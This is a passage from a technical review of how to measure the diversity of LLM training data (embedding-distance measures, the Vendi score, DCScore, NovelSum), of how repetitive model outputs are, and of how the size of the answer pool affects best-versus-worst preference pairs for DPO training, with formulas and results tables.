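Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested average distance and other measures more systematically in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separate diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the samples are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built series of five datasets with 10,000 elements, in which only that component changed, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Some series used artificial vectors and others used texts on Wikipedia topics. Average pairwise distance is the most common of the 21 measures in their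 survey, but several alternatives performed better on all three components. Graph entropy, which treats the embeddings as a network and measures its structure, performed best overall.

The formula for reused queries suggests why average distance responds weakly to variety. If we replace queries with topics and take many samples per topic, the average is close to $b - (b-w)/q$, where $q$ is now the number of topics. With the same distances as before, going from 10 topics to 50 raises the average only from 0.74 to 0.79. A modest change in the distance between topics would affect it more.

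Average distance is still widely used, which is why *emb-diversity* (2026), a software tool with 22 such measures, includes it among its three defaults.

### How the embedding model changes the answer

An embedding keeps some features of a text and loses others, so the average distance reflects only differences in the features it keeps. *emb-diversity* lets users measure diversity of style separately from diversity of meaning, because a dataset can have much more of one than the other. For example, a thousand answers on unrelated topics, all with the same opening sentence and bulleted layout, would be diverse in meaning but not in style.

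Average distance depends heavily on the embedding model. Yang and colleagues computed embeddings with LLaMA-3-8B for one set of experiments and with Qwen-2.5-7B for another. Random samples from the same pool had an average distance of 0.634 with LLaMA and 0.230 with Qwen, so figures from papers that use different embedding models are hard to compare. The model can also change which dataset ranks as more diverse. Samples from the Alpaca dataset were more diverse than samples from WizardLM with LLaMA's embeddings (0.605 against 0.578) but less diverse with Qwen's (0.189 against 0.211).

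Text length also affects average distance. Yang and colleagues removed samples of fewer than 256 tokens, partly because short texts tended to be outliers in the embedding space. A dataset that gradually gains or loses very short answers could therefore change its average distance while covering the same range of subjects. Yang and colleagues also computed each embedding from at most the first 256 tokens, to limit the effect of varying lengths. This truncation is a problem for preference data, because two long answers that begin alike have nearly identical embeddings even if one goes wrong near the end. Embedding the prompt together with the answer makes this worse, because a long shared prompt can use up many of the 256 tokens.

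### Do other measures predict training results better?

The simplest alternatives compare wording. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, and BLEU distance is low when two texts share many short sequences of words. Neither measures differences in meaning well. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" differ by only two letters, while two paraphrases of the same sentence may share hardly any phrases. Yang and colleagues tested neither measure, but the vocabulary measures they did test had a weak negative correlation with training results.

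The Vendi score starts from a table of similarities between all samples. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it through the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table, which, after division by $n$, add up to one:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is an effective number of different samples. It is 1 if all samples are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. In the example with 100 texts, the dataset with two repeated texts scores 2.0 and the one with 100 different texts scores about 12, which reverses the order that average distance gives. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to different orders, and Yang and colleagues chose one suited to datasets in which some kinds of sample are much rarer than others. Their printed values seem to be 10,000 times too large for the usual scale, since one sample repeated 10,000 times should score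 1 but is listed as 10,800. With that correction, the datasets with 100 distinct samples score about 50 and the random ones about 1,600, although average distance showed no difference between them.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, propose DCScore, which asks how easily each sample can be told apart from the rest. It turns the similarities $K_{ij}$ between samples into probabilities and adds up the probability that each sample is matched to itself:

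$$\mathrm{DCScore} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(K_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(K_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Merging a dataset with an exact copy of itself leaves the score unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also present the score as an effective number that equals $n$ when all samples are distinct, but whether it does depends on the setting $\tau$. For 100 samples with cosine similarities of zero, the score is 99.6 if $\tau$ is 0.1 and 2.7 if $\tau$ is 1.

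DCScore was validated on texts generated at a range of sampling temperatures, where a higher temperature makes a model's output more random. Its rank correlations with temperature were 0.98 or higher. The Vendi score and a simple count of distinct word sequences did equally well, so this test doesn't show which measure is better. Agreement with three human judges was lower, between 0.79 and 0.90. It was weakest where many texts had the same beginning, because the judges ignored these shared beginnings, which affected the score.

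Zhu and colleagues also trained text classifiers on some of the generated data. When the prompt contained no examples, raising the temperature increased DCScore from 482 to 2,082 and accuracy from 89.1% to 90.4%. When the prompt contained examples, the least diverse dataset had a DCScore of 1,376, but the classifier trained on it was only 70.1% accurate. More diversity therefore helped slightly among datasets generated without examples, but DCScore was not a useful way to compare the two prompting methods.

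Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of average distance as a predictor. They correlated each measure with the results of LLaMA models trained on 53 datasets and Qwen models trained on 25. The table shows the mean of two correlation coefficients, one based on values and one on ranks.

| Measure | What it calculates | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance | Mean distance over all comparisons | 0.76 | 0.51 |
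| Nearest-neighbour distance | Mean distance to the closest other sample | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different samples | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Log-determinant | Volume spanned by the samples | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia | Squared distances to the nearest of 200 cluster centres | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Partition entropy | How evenly samples fill 1,000 regions of the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
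| NovelSum | Distances weighted by closeness and local density | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Average distance has some predictive value, though the LLaMA figure probably overstates it. Some of those datasets consist of one sample repeated 10,000 times, so their average distance is zero, and a few such extreme points can raise a correlation considerably. The rank correlation is 0.67 for average distance and 0.85 for the Vendi score.

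The log-determinant and the condition number, another occasional measure of diversity, both fail to distinguish between datasets that contain repeated samples. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix, and it is high when the samples use few of the available directions. If two rows of a square similarity table are identical, its determinant is zero and its condition number is infinite. All of the datasets with repeated samples therefore had a log-determinant of minus infinity, whether they contained one distinct sample or 5,000. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested the condition number.

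NovelSum is Yang and colleagues' own measure. For each sample $x_i$ it adds up the distances to all other samples, with the $k$-th nearest weighted by $1/k$:

$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i(j)}\; \rho(x_j)^{0.5}\; d(x_i, x_j)$$

The factor $\rho$ is larger in dense regions of the pool the samples are drawn from. Yang and colleagues reason that problems in mathematics or code lie close together in embedding space but can still teach different things. Repeated samples lower the score because their nearest neighbours, which have the most weight, are at distance zero.

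The 0.97 correlation calls for some caution because it depends on NovelSum's settings. Doubling the weight on closeness lowers it to 0.81, and doubling the exponent on density lowers it to 0.76. If the LLaMA results guided the choice of these settings, the 0.90 on Qwen is more reliable. A selection experiment also supports NovelSum. Training on 10,000 samples chosen to maximise it produced a combined score of 1.55, against 1.20 for random samples and 1.32 for the best older method. Those samples also had the highest average distance of any dataset, at 0.821, so the two measures sometimes agree.

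All of this evidence comes from instruction tuning and text classification. None of these studies tests whether a diversity measure predicts the results of DPO, and it is not obvious what to embed when the data are preference pairs. *ANYPREFER* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to rate the quality and diversity of each finished pair separately, so the rating can reflect whether the two answers differ but not whether the dataset already contains many similar pairs. Embedding only the chosen answers would miss the contrast that DPO learns from. One could instead embed both answers, subtract the rejected answer's vector from the chosen answer's, and average the distances between these differences. A pair about tax law and a pair about gardening would then count as similar if, in both, the chosen answer differed mainly in being more polite.

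## Why do later samples from the same model add less?

A model has a limited range of likely answers to a prompt, so the more answers it has given, the more often the next one repeats an earlier one. Returns diminish in this way even if the model, prompts and answer quality stay the same, and average pairwise distance does not reflect the decline. Chat models often start repeating themselves within ten answers, but AlignEZ used base models, which have not had the preference training that seems to cause some of this repetition.

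### Counting kinds of answer

Suppose a model can give $K$ kinds of answer to a prompt, all equally likely. One draw misses a particular kind with probability $1 - 1/K$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1 - 1/K)^n$. Adding up the chances of having seen each kind gives the expected number of kinds seen, or coverage:

$$C(n) = K\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^n\right)$$

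The table uses $K = 1{,}000$. For the last column, two answers of the same kind are 0.2 apart and two answers of different kinds are 0.8 apart.

| Draws | Expected kinds seen | Chance that the next draw is a new kind | Expected average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99% | 0.799 |
| 100 | 95 | 90% | 0.799 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 37% | 0.799 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 0.7% | 0.799 |

Suppose a model samples independently from 1,000 equally likely kinds of response. On average, the first thousand samples produce about 632 different kinds, the second thousand add 232 new ones, and the third thousand add 85. Seeing all 1,000 kinds takes about 7,500 samples on average.

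The average distance stays flat, as it does for any independent draws from an unchanging source. A developer who tracked only this measure could not tell a dataset of 100 answers, where the next one is probably new, from a dataset of 5,000, where the next one is almost certainly a repeat.

Repeats can still be useful in preference data. If roughly two in five labels are doubtful, as in AlignEZ, a second pair that makes the same comparison adds another judgment of which answer is better. This helps correct noise in the labels, but it doesn't show the model anything new.

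### Common and rare answers

Real answers are not equally likely. If kind $k$ has probability $p_k$, the expected coverage is

$$C(n) = \sum_k \left(1 - (1 - p_k)^n\right)$$

and the kind first appears after $1/p_k$ draws on average. For a given number of kinds, equal probabilities give the highest coverage, so the table above is a best case.

If a prompt has 21 kinds of answer, one with a probability of 80% and twenty with 1% each, ten draws contain 2.9 kinds on average, compared with 8.1 if all 21 were equally likely. A hundred draws contain 13.7 instead of 20.8. Collecting every kind takes about 360 draws on average instead of 77, and around 288 of them are the common answer. With the same distances as before, the average distance is about 0.41 in the unequal case and 0.77 in the equal one, at any sample size. The average distance therefore reflects how concentrated a model's answers are,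 but not how many kinds of answer a dataset already contains.

In an extreme example, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025, *Verbalized Sampling*) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name a US state 100 times. It answered "California" 95 times and named only one other state. One hundred random picks from the fifty states would have covered about 43 of them. Across 40 such questions, each with at least 20 correct answers, 100 separate draws covered about 10% of the correct answers on average. Coverage rose to 64% when the prompt requested lists of answers, so the models could produce many more correct answers than the separate draws showed.

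Longer lists also bring diminishing returns. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for all the answers it could give to simple questions. Coverage was 48% after ten answers, 92% after a hundred and 97% after a thousand.

### How varied are the answers of real models?

The number of kinds of answer a model gives depends on what counts as different. Almost every long answer is new in its exact wording, but far fewer are new in their ideas. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A classifier trained to make this judgement agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

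They then drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models at temperature 1, using 1,100 prompts that invite varied answers. The average number of different answers ranged from 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o averaged 2.88, roughly what it would get by choosing at random among three equally likely answers. Even eight people from a single institution gave more varied answers than most of the models. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family, although some of the small models' variety came from poor answers. Despite its greater variety, Llama 3.2 1B scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama on a measure that combines novelty with quality.

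In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured similarity with embeddings instead. They drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries from real users, again at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to one query was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated queries had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that that comparison exaggerates the repetition. Any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and some vocabulary, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in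 *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

These figures also show that average distance is a weak measure of how much ideas vary. Different ideas for the same prompt were about 0.3 apart in cosine distance, while answers to unrelated prompts were about 0.9 apart. The average for a dataset with many prompts therefore depends mostly on the prompts, and a model could settle on one idea per prompt without changing it much.

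Schaeffer and colleagues also examined ideas directly by collecting 750 metaphors about time from 15 models outside the original study and having a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and many other images, such as a glacier or a candle, appeared much less often. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%. Nobody has a matching sample of human answers, and people have compared time to a river for millennia, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Even if they are, the answers are just as redundant for a developer who wants varied training data.

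Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for preference data in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset. They sampled sets of four candidate answers from each of 21 models at temperature 1, using everyday requests such as travel recommendations and writing help. A judge based on GPT-4o then checked which values the answers reflected. On average, only 15% of the sets had an answer that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief, and 30% had one that reflected survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security. (These figures imply that 85% and 70% of sets lacked such answers, but the paper's text gives 60–80%.) In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, many respondents preferred answers of these kinds.

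If every answer had the same independent chance of reflecting traditional values, 15% of sets would correspond to about 4% of answers, and a developer could find such answers by sampling more. But the chance probably varies between prompts, and where it is close to zero, sampling more from the same prompt would hardly help. A model can't learn to prefer a kind of answer from a preference pair if neither text in the pair is that kind of answer.

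Models also repeat themselves on tasks with checkable answers. *PRISM* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that models reuse the same solution patterns in reasoning problems, which limits the gains from sampling more solutions.

### Do other models fill the gaps?

Drawing answers from several models adds less variety than one might expect, because their most common answers are often the same. The river metaphors came from models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the English answers of all 21 models in the Community Alignment study leaned towards secular and self-expressive values.

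Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same query. The lower end is no higher than the similarity Schaeffer and colleagues reported between different ideas, so it doesn't show that the models agree. The upper end is stronger evidence, and some of the overlap was word for word. For example, two versions of Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

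In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to a query, 50 from each of 25 models, and selected the 50 that were most similar to one another. These came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The result falls between the two, so a second model can add something new, but its answers partly overlap with the first model's.

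### Four causes of narrow output

Later samples add less when they come from few prompts, because each prompt has a limited supply of answers. If every prompt has three equally likely kinds of answer, and no two prompts share any, then 1,000 answers to one prompt cover three kinds. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts cover about 295, and one answer to each of 1,000 prompts covers 1,000. If a model also writes the prompts, the coverage formula applies to them too, because the model will eventually repeat prompts.

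**Fixed templates.** Putting the same words around every query can limit a model to part of the range of answers it could produce. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor prompt on twelve topics. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the answers' embeddings spread. The strongest rewordings also reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the extra spread may have been in wording.

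**Low sampling temperature.** When a model chooses each token, it takes the probability of every option to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results. If two options have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%. The rarer option then takes 17 draws on average to appear instead of five, and at a temperature of zero it never appears.

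However, a higher temperature doesn't reliably produce a wider range of ideas. In the Community Alignment study, coverage of values did not rise steadily as the temperature went from 0 to 0.5 to 1. When Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less probable than the most probable one, 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that human ratings don't show that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other settings.

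**Earlier preference training.** *Verbalized Sampling* attributes some of the narrowing to the people who label preference data, because they tend to favour familiar text. It models their reward as the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for how probable the answer is under the base model:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The model that best trades reward against the penalty for change multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in the derivation of DPO. Substituting the biased reward gives

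$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Among equally good answers, training raises each answer's probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. Lowering the temperature does the same to the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose three equally good answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% before training. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The rarest answer then appears about once in 46 draws, compared with once in 10 before training.

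*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters still found the more probable answer more helpful, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 and 0.65 for two base models. These estimates depend on the rating scale and on probabilities averaged per token, so one cannot predict the narrowing simply by dividing them by a developer's $\beta$. The paper also reports that post-training reduced the diversity of models' output.

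This last cause cannot explain the AlignEZ result. Adila and colleagues describe their models as "neither aligned nor instruction-tuned", so no earlier preference training had narrowed them. The chat-model measurements above are therefore a poor guide to how quickly AlignEZ's samples would repeat. Base models can still be repetitive in other ways. When Adila and colleagues prompted the base Llama 3.1 8B for one sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y, it wrote more than thirty sentences beginning "You are".

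A fixed template or a low temperature could make AlignEZ's samples similar from the start, but neither would make their average distance fall as the model generated more. The distance could fall if the model had a small set of queries and returned to ones it had already answered. Limited coverage is a good reason for Adila and colleagues to expect diminishing returns from more samples, but the falling distance they measured must have another cause.

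## Do more responses per prompt give better preference pairs?

Sampling more answers per prompt improves preference pairs at first, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Developers usually pair the best answer with the worst, and pairs chosen this way from a very large pool of answers can produce a worse model than pairs from a small pool. The rejected answer seems to cause most of the harm, since using a less extreme one from the same pool avoids it. The number of pairs isn't a factor, because each prompt supplies one pair however many answers the model writes.

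### How fast the best answer improves

Suppose that a reward model's scores for the answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution. The expected lead of the best of $n$ answers over the average answer, in standard deviations, is

$$E_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$, so $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the probability that all the other answers score lower. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general form of the integral and evaluates it numerically. The result is 1.163 for five answers, matching a University of Washington table, and about 2.75 for 200. By symmetry, the worst answer is equally far below the average.

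The first four extra answers therefore raise the expected best score by 1.16 standard deviations, while the next 195 add only 1.58. The gains shrink even if scores aren't normally distributed. If no two answers have the same score, each of $n$ independent answers is equally likely to be the best, so the sixth has one chance in six of beating the first five, and the 201st has one chance in 201 of beating the first 200.

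*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), which pairs the best and worst answers from a pool, cites earlier findings that five answers per prompt are enough for significant gains. When *DCRM* (2025), which selects pairs by a heuristic score, enlarged the pool from five answers to eight, the trained model's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose only from 22.41 to 23.35. The paper suggests this may be because using a single source model limits the diversity of the answers. That may be true, but slow improvement would be normal even without such a limit. If answer quality is normally distributed, the expected best answer rises only from 1.16 to 1.42 standard deviations above the mean.

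Each additional answer adds less value, so a developer can also stop early. *BEACON* (2025) starts with three answers per prompt and checks after each new one whether to continue, up to a maximum of 16. The average number of answers it uses tends to fall in later rounds of DPO.

### Best against worst, from five answers to 400

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests larger pools in the most detail. It uses four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each fine-tuned on chat data, and the official Instruct versions of both. Each model answered each UltraFeedback prompt between 5 and 200 times at a temperature of 0.8. The reward model ArmoRM scored the answers, and DPO then trained the model on the best and worst answer to each prompt.

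The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of 805 questions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers. As the pool grew, the fine-tuned Llama's score fluctuated, and the scores of the fine-tuned Mistral and Llama Instruct fell. Mistral Instruct's score rose slightly before it fell too.

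The table combines the scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one test with 400 answers, with the expected values for normally distributed rewards.

| Answers per prompt | Expected lead of the best | Expected gap between best and worst | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.73 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 4.64 | 43.0% |
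| 200 | 2.75 | 5.49 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 5.94 | 42.0% |

Going from two answers to five was clearly worthwhile, and going from five to twenty may have helped a little. Beyond twenty, the model did worse even though the chosen answers had higher rewards. A plain win rate near 45% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the drop from 45.2% to 42.0% would not be convincing alone. The similar pattern in other models makes the drop more credible.

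Despite this decline, training on the best and worst of 400 answers raised the model's win rate well above the 23.8% it had before DPO. The larger pool used more computation for a smaller gain than a smaller pool did.

### Choosing a less extreme rejected answer

To find out which answer in the pair was responsible, Xiao and colleagues picked seven of the 200 answers to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those with rewards closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers allow 21 pairings in which the chosen answer has the higher reward. The researchers trained each of the four models separately on each pairing, which produced 84 trained models.

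The best results usually came from pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two below. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.18% with this pairing. It scored 34.63% when the chosen answer stayed the same but the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean, so too little contrast did far more harm than too much. None of the 84 models scored below its starting point.

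Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 400 answers per prompt. The cells give Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
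| 2 above the mean | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen answer was the best one, it made little difference whether the rejected answer was average or two standard deviations below average. Results fell sharply only at the ends of the range. The right-hand column also suggests that the chosen answer doesn't have to be the best of hundreds. Assuming a normal distribution, the best of about 27 answers is on average two standard deviations above the mean.

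Xiao and colleagues also tried positions three and four standard deviations from the mean and found no significant difference from using the best or worst answer. But if rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 answers is on average only 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the answer closest to four below is nearly always the lowest one. The four-standard-deviation dataset would then be almost identical to the best-and-worst dataset, and the half-point difference between their results (43.1% and 43.6%) would be a rough guide to the noise.

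Their proposed method takes the best of all $n$ answers as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a proxy for an answer two standard deviations below the mean, but on average it is only 1.16 below. It is at least two below for about 11% of prompts. The error has little effect, because the table shows similar results for any rejected answer between the mean and two standard deviations below it.

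The paper reports a score of 49.1% for this method at 400 answers, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best answer with the worst. However, that score and the plain win rate beside it (50.2%) match the results for a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean, so they may not come from using the worst of five. The paper plots the runs that did use the worst of five up to 200 answers. Performance rises for all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama Instruct between 100 and 200. In a test with a second reward model, Skywork, performance rose and then levelled off.

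Even at face value, 49.1% is a modest improvement for eighty times as much generation. It is 3.9 points above Xiao and colleagues' result with five answers, and only 0.9 points above the 48.2% that the SimPO paper reported for the same model with DPO and five answers. Other abilities hardly changed. On grade-school math problems, the model scored 76.9% with five answers per prompt and 77.3% with 200.

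### Why the worst answer is a poor choice

One possible cause is error in the reward model. If a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an error, the highest score tends to go to an answer with a favourable error. Normally distributed errors would not cause a decline, though. If quality and error are both normal with a standard deviation of one, error accounts for half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average score at every pool size, but that answer's true quality still rises, from 0.82 above average with five answers to 1.94 with 200.

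Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one answer in 100 has a feature that causes the reward model to give it the top score. The chance that such an answer is chosen is 5% with a pool of five, 18% with twenty and 87% with 200. Errors can also occur at the bottom of the ranking, where a good answer with an unusual format might receive the lowest score.

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain why larger pools make training more dependent on the reward model. If chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

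$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Let $F$ be the share of the model's answers that score below $y$. If the chosen answer is the best of one batch of $n$ and the rejected answer is the worst of another, the ratio in brackets is $(F/(1-F))^{n-1}$. For an answer that beats 90% of the others, this is 6,561 with five answers and more than $10^{18}$ with twenty. One pass over the data leaves a model far from this target, but as $n$ grows, the target increasingly favours whatever the reward model ranks highest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) proves that, in the reward implied by such data, the margins between answers grow linearly with the size of the pool. It treats this as an advantage because larger margins make the reward easier to learn.

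The other possible cause is that the worst of several hundred answers is too easy to tell from the best. It may be off-topic or broken, and the model rarely produces answers like it. Learning to avoid an answer that appears once in 200 samples does little to improve the other 199. The worst of five answers is more likely to contain a mistake that the model makes regularly.

Xiao and colleagues' training curves are consistent with this. Of six datasets that used the best answer as the chosen response, the one that used the worst answer as the rejected response gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They interpret this as overfitting and argue that a large reward gap saturates the DPO loss, which leaves the model little to learn from. But the DPO loss does not use the reward model's scores, so a large gap can weaken the training signal only if it makes the two answers easier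 for the model to tell apart.

*Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues took the chosen answers from an existing dataset and had the model write 32 more for each prompt. As rejected answers, they kept only those least similar to the chosen one in embedding space. A stricter filter made the labels more accurate because it removed answers that were as good as the chosen one. Yet the strictest filters made the trained model worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to rejected answers that were irrelevant or too easy to distinguish from the chosen one. They settled on keeping the least similar quarter.

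Neither cause is proven, and both may contribute. Replacing only the rejected answer recovered about seven points at 400 answers, so errors in the chosen answers cannot explain most of the decline. To separate the remaining explanations, someone would have to read the lowest-scoring answers and count how many are bad in trivial ways and how many are good but misjudged by the reward model.

### Quality or contrast?

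A larger pool of responses raises both the quality of the chosen answer and its lead over the rejected one. Pan and colleagues tried to separate these effects using a supervised fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and five answers of graded quality for each UltraFeedback prompt. When they always rejected the worst answer, improving the chosen answer raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they always chose the best answer, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 regardless of which answer they rejected.

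The first comparison also widens the gap, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to control for it. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4. Training the model only to imitate the chosen answers gave a score of 35.8 on UltraFeedback, close to the 37.6 from DPO with rejected answers that the model generated during training.

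Of the ways Pan and colleagues paired graded answers, best against worst produced the highest AlpacaEval score. This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, but Pan's worst answer was the lowest of five grades, while the rejected answers that did harm in Xiao's study were the lowest of 60 or more. Both results can hold if rejected answers do harm only when they are extreme.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same Tülu model and used a 70-billion-parameter judge to score answers from 0 to 9. Training on pairs whose scores differed by two or three points gave an average benchmark score 1.29 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of one, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of four or more. With the distribution of gaps kept the same, pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 beat pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.35 points.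 These results support the view that the quality of the chosen answer matters and that too large a gap hurts. However, the answers came from 17 models, so a large gap may partly reflect differences in style between a strong model and a weak one.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, reached a similar conclusion by selecting prompts. They compared prompts whose answers varied widely in quality with prompts whose answers were consistently good. After DPO on a third of UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B scored 8.59 on AlpacaEval with the first kind and 17.73 with the second. The result was less clear for Mistral-7B, which scored 6.86 and 6.65.

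Geng and colleagues put more weight on contrast. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning the difference between two answers, even if neither is better than what it already writes. In a small demonstration, they started with a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, far beyond either example, because the model had learned to use more headings rather than a particular number.

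In Geng and colleagues' larger experiments, also with Tülu 3, chosen answers had to be roughly as good as the model's own. Better ones helped little more, and widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers stopped helping beyond about 0.55 points. Pan and colleagues' results look different partly because they emphasise AlpacaEval, where scores moved by more than ten points, while Geng and colleagues averaged over eleven benchmarks. Pan and colleagues' scores on general knowledge and mathematics moved by less than four points.

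These findings suggest that a moderate pool is enough for self-generated pairs. The best of five answers is already better than the model's average, and the gap between the best and worst is usually more than two standard deviations. The findings don't show how large the pool can get before the rejected answer becomes too extreme, because the studies measure gaps on different scales and mostly use answers from several models.

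### Keeping more than two answers

Best-against-worst selection discards 198 of every 200 answers. Liu and colleagues kept more of them by pairing one chosen answer with up to 16 rejected ones. This increases the number of pairs, but not the number of prompts or chosen answers. On a test of harmlessness and helpfulness, the model's win rate against the reference answers rose from 82.3% with one rejected answer to 83.7% with eight and 85.5% with 16. On two general chat datasets, eight rejected answers were enough to get most of the gain.

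Their explanation is that good answers to a prompt resemble one another, while bad answers differ in many ways. Each answer contributes to the direction in which training moves the model's weights, and averaging over more rejected answers makes that direction less noisy. If the contributions of chosen and rejected answers are independent, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the variance with one chosen answer and $m$ rejected ones is

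$$\sigma_1^2 + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{m}$$

With $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 3$, one pair has a variance of 10. Using nine rejected answers reduces it to 2, as good as five separate pairs. No number of rejected answers can reduce it below 1, the equivalent of ten pairs, because the noise from the single chosen answer remains. Extra rejected answers therefore have diminishing returns too, but using a large pool this way does not push the selection towards the pool's extremes.

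### A decline without a loss of diversity

The decline that Xiao and colleagues found came from the selection rule, which picked worse pairs as the pool of answers grew. The prompts, the number of pairs and the model that wrote the answers all stayed the same, and the larger pool contained at least as many kinds of answer as the smaller one. A developer can therefore fix the problem by choosing a different rejected answer, without generating more, whereas a shortage of variety would call for new prompts or another source of answers.

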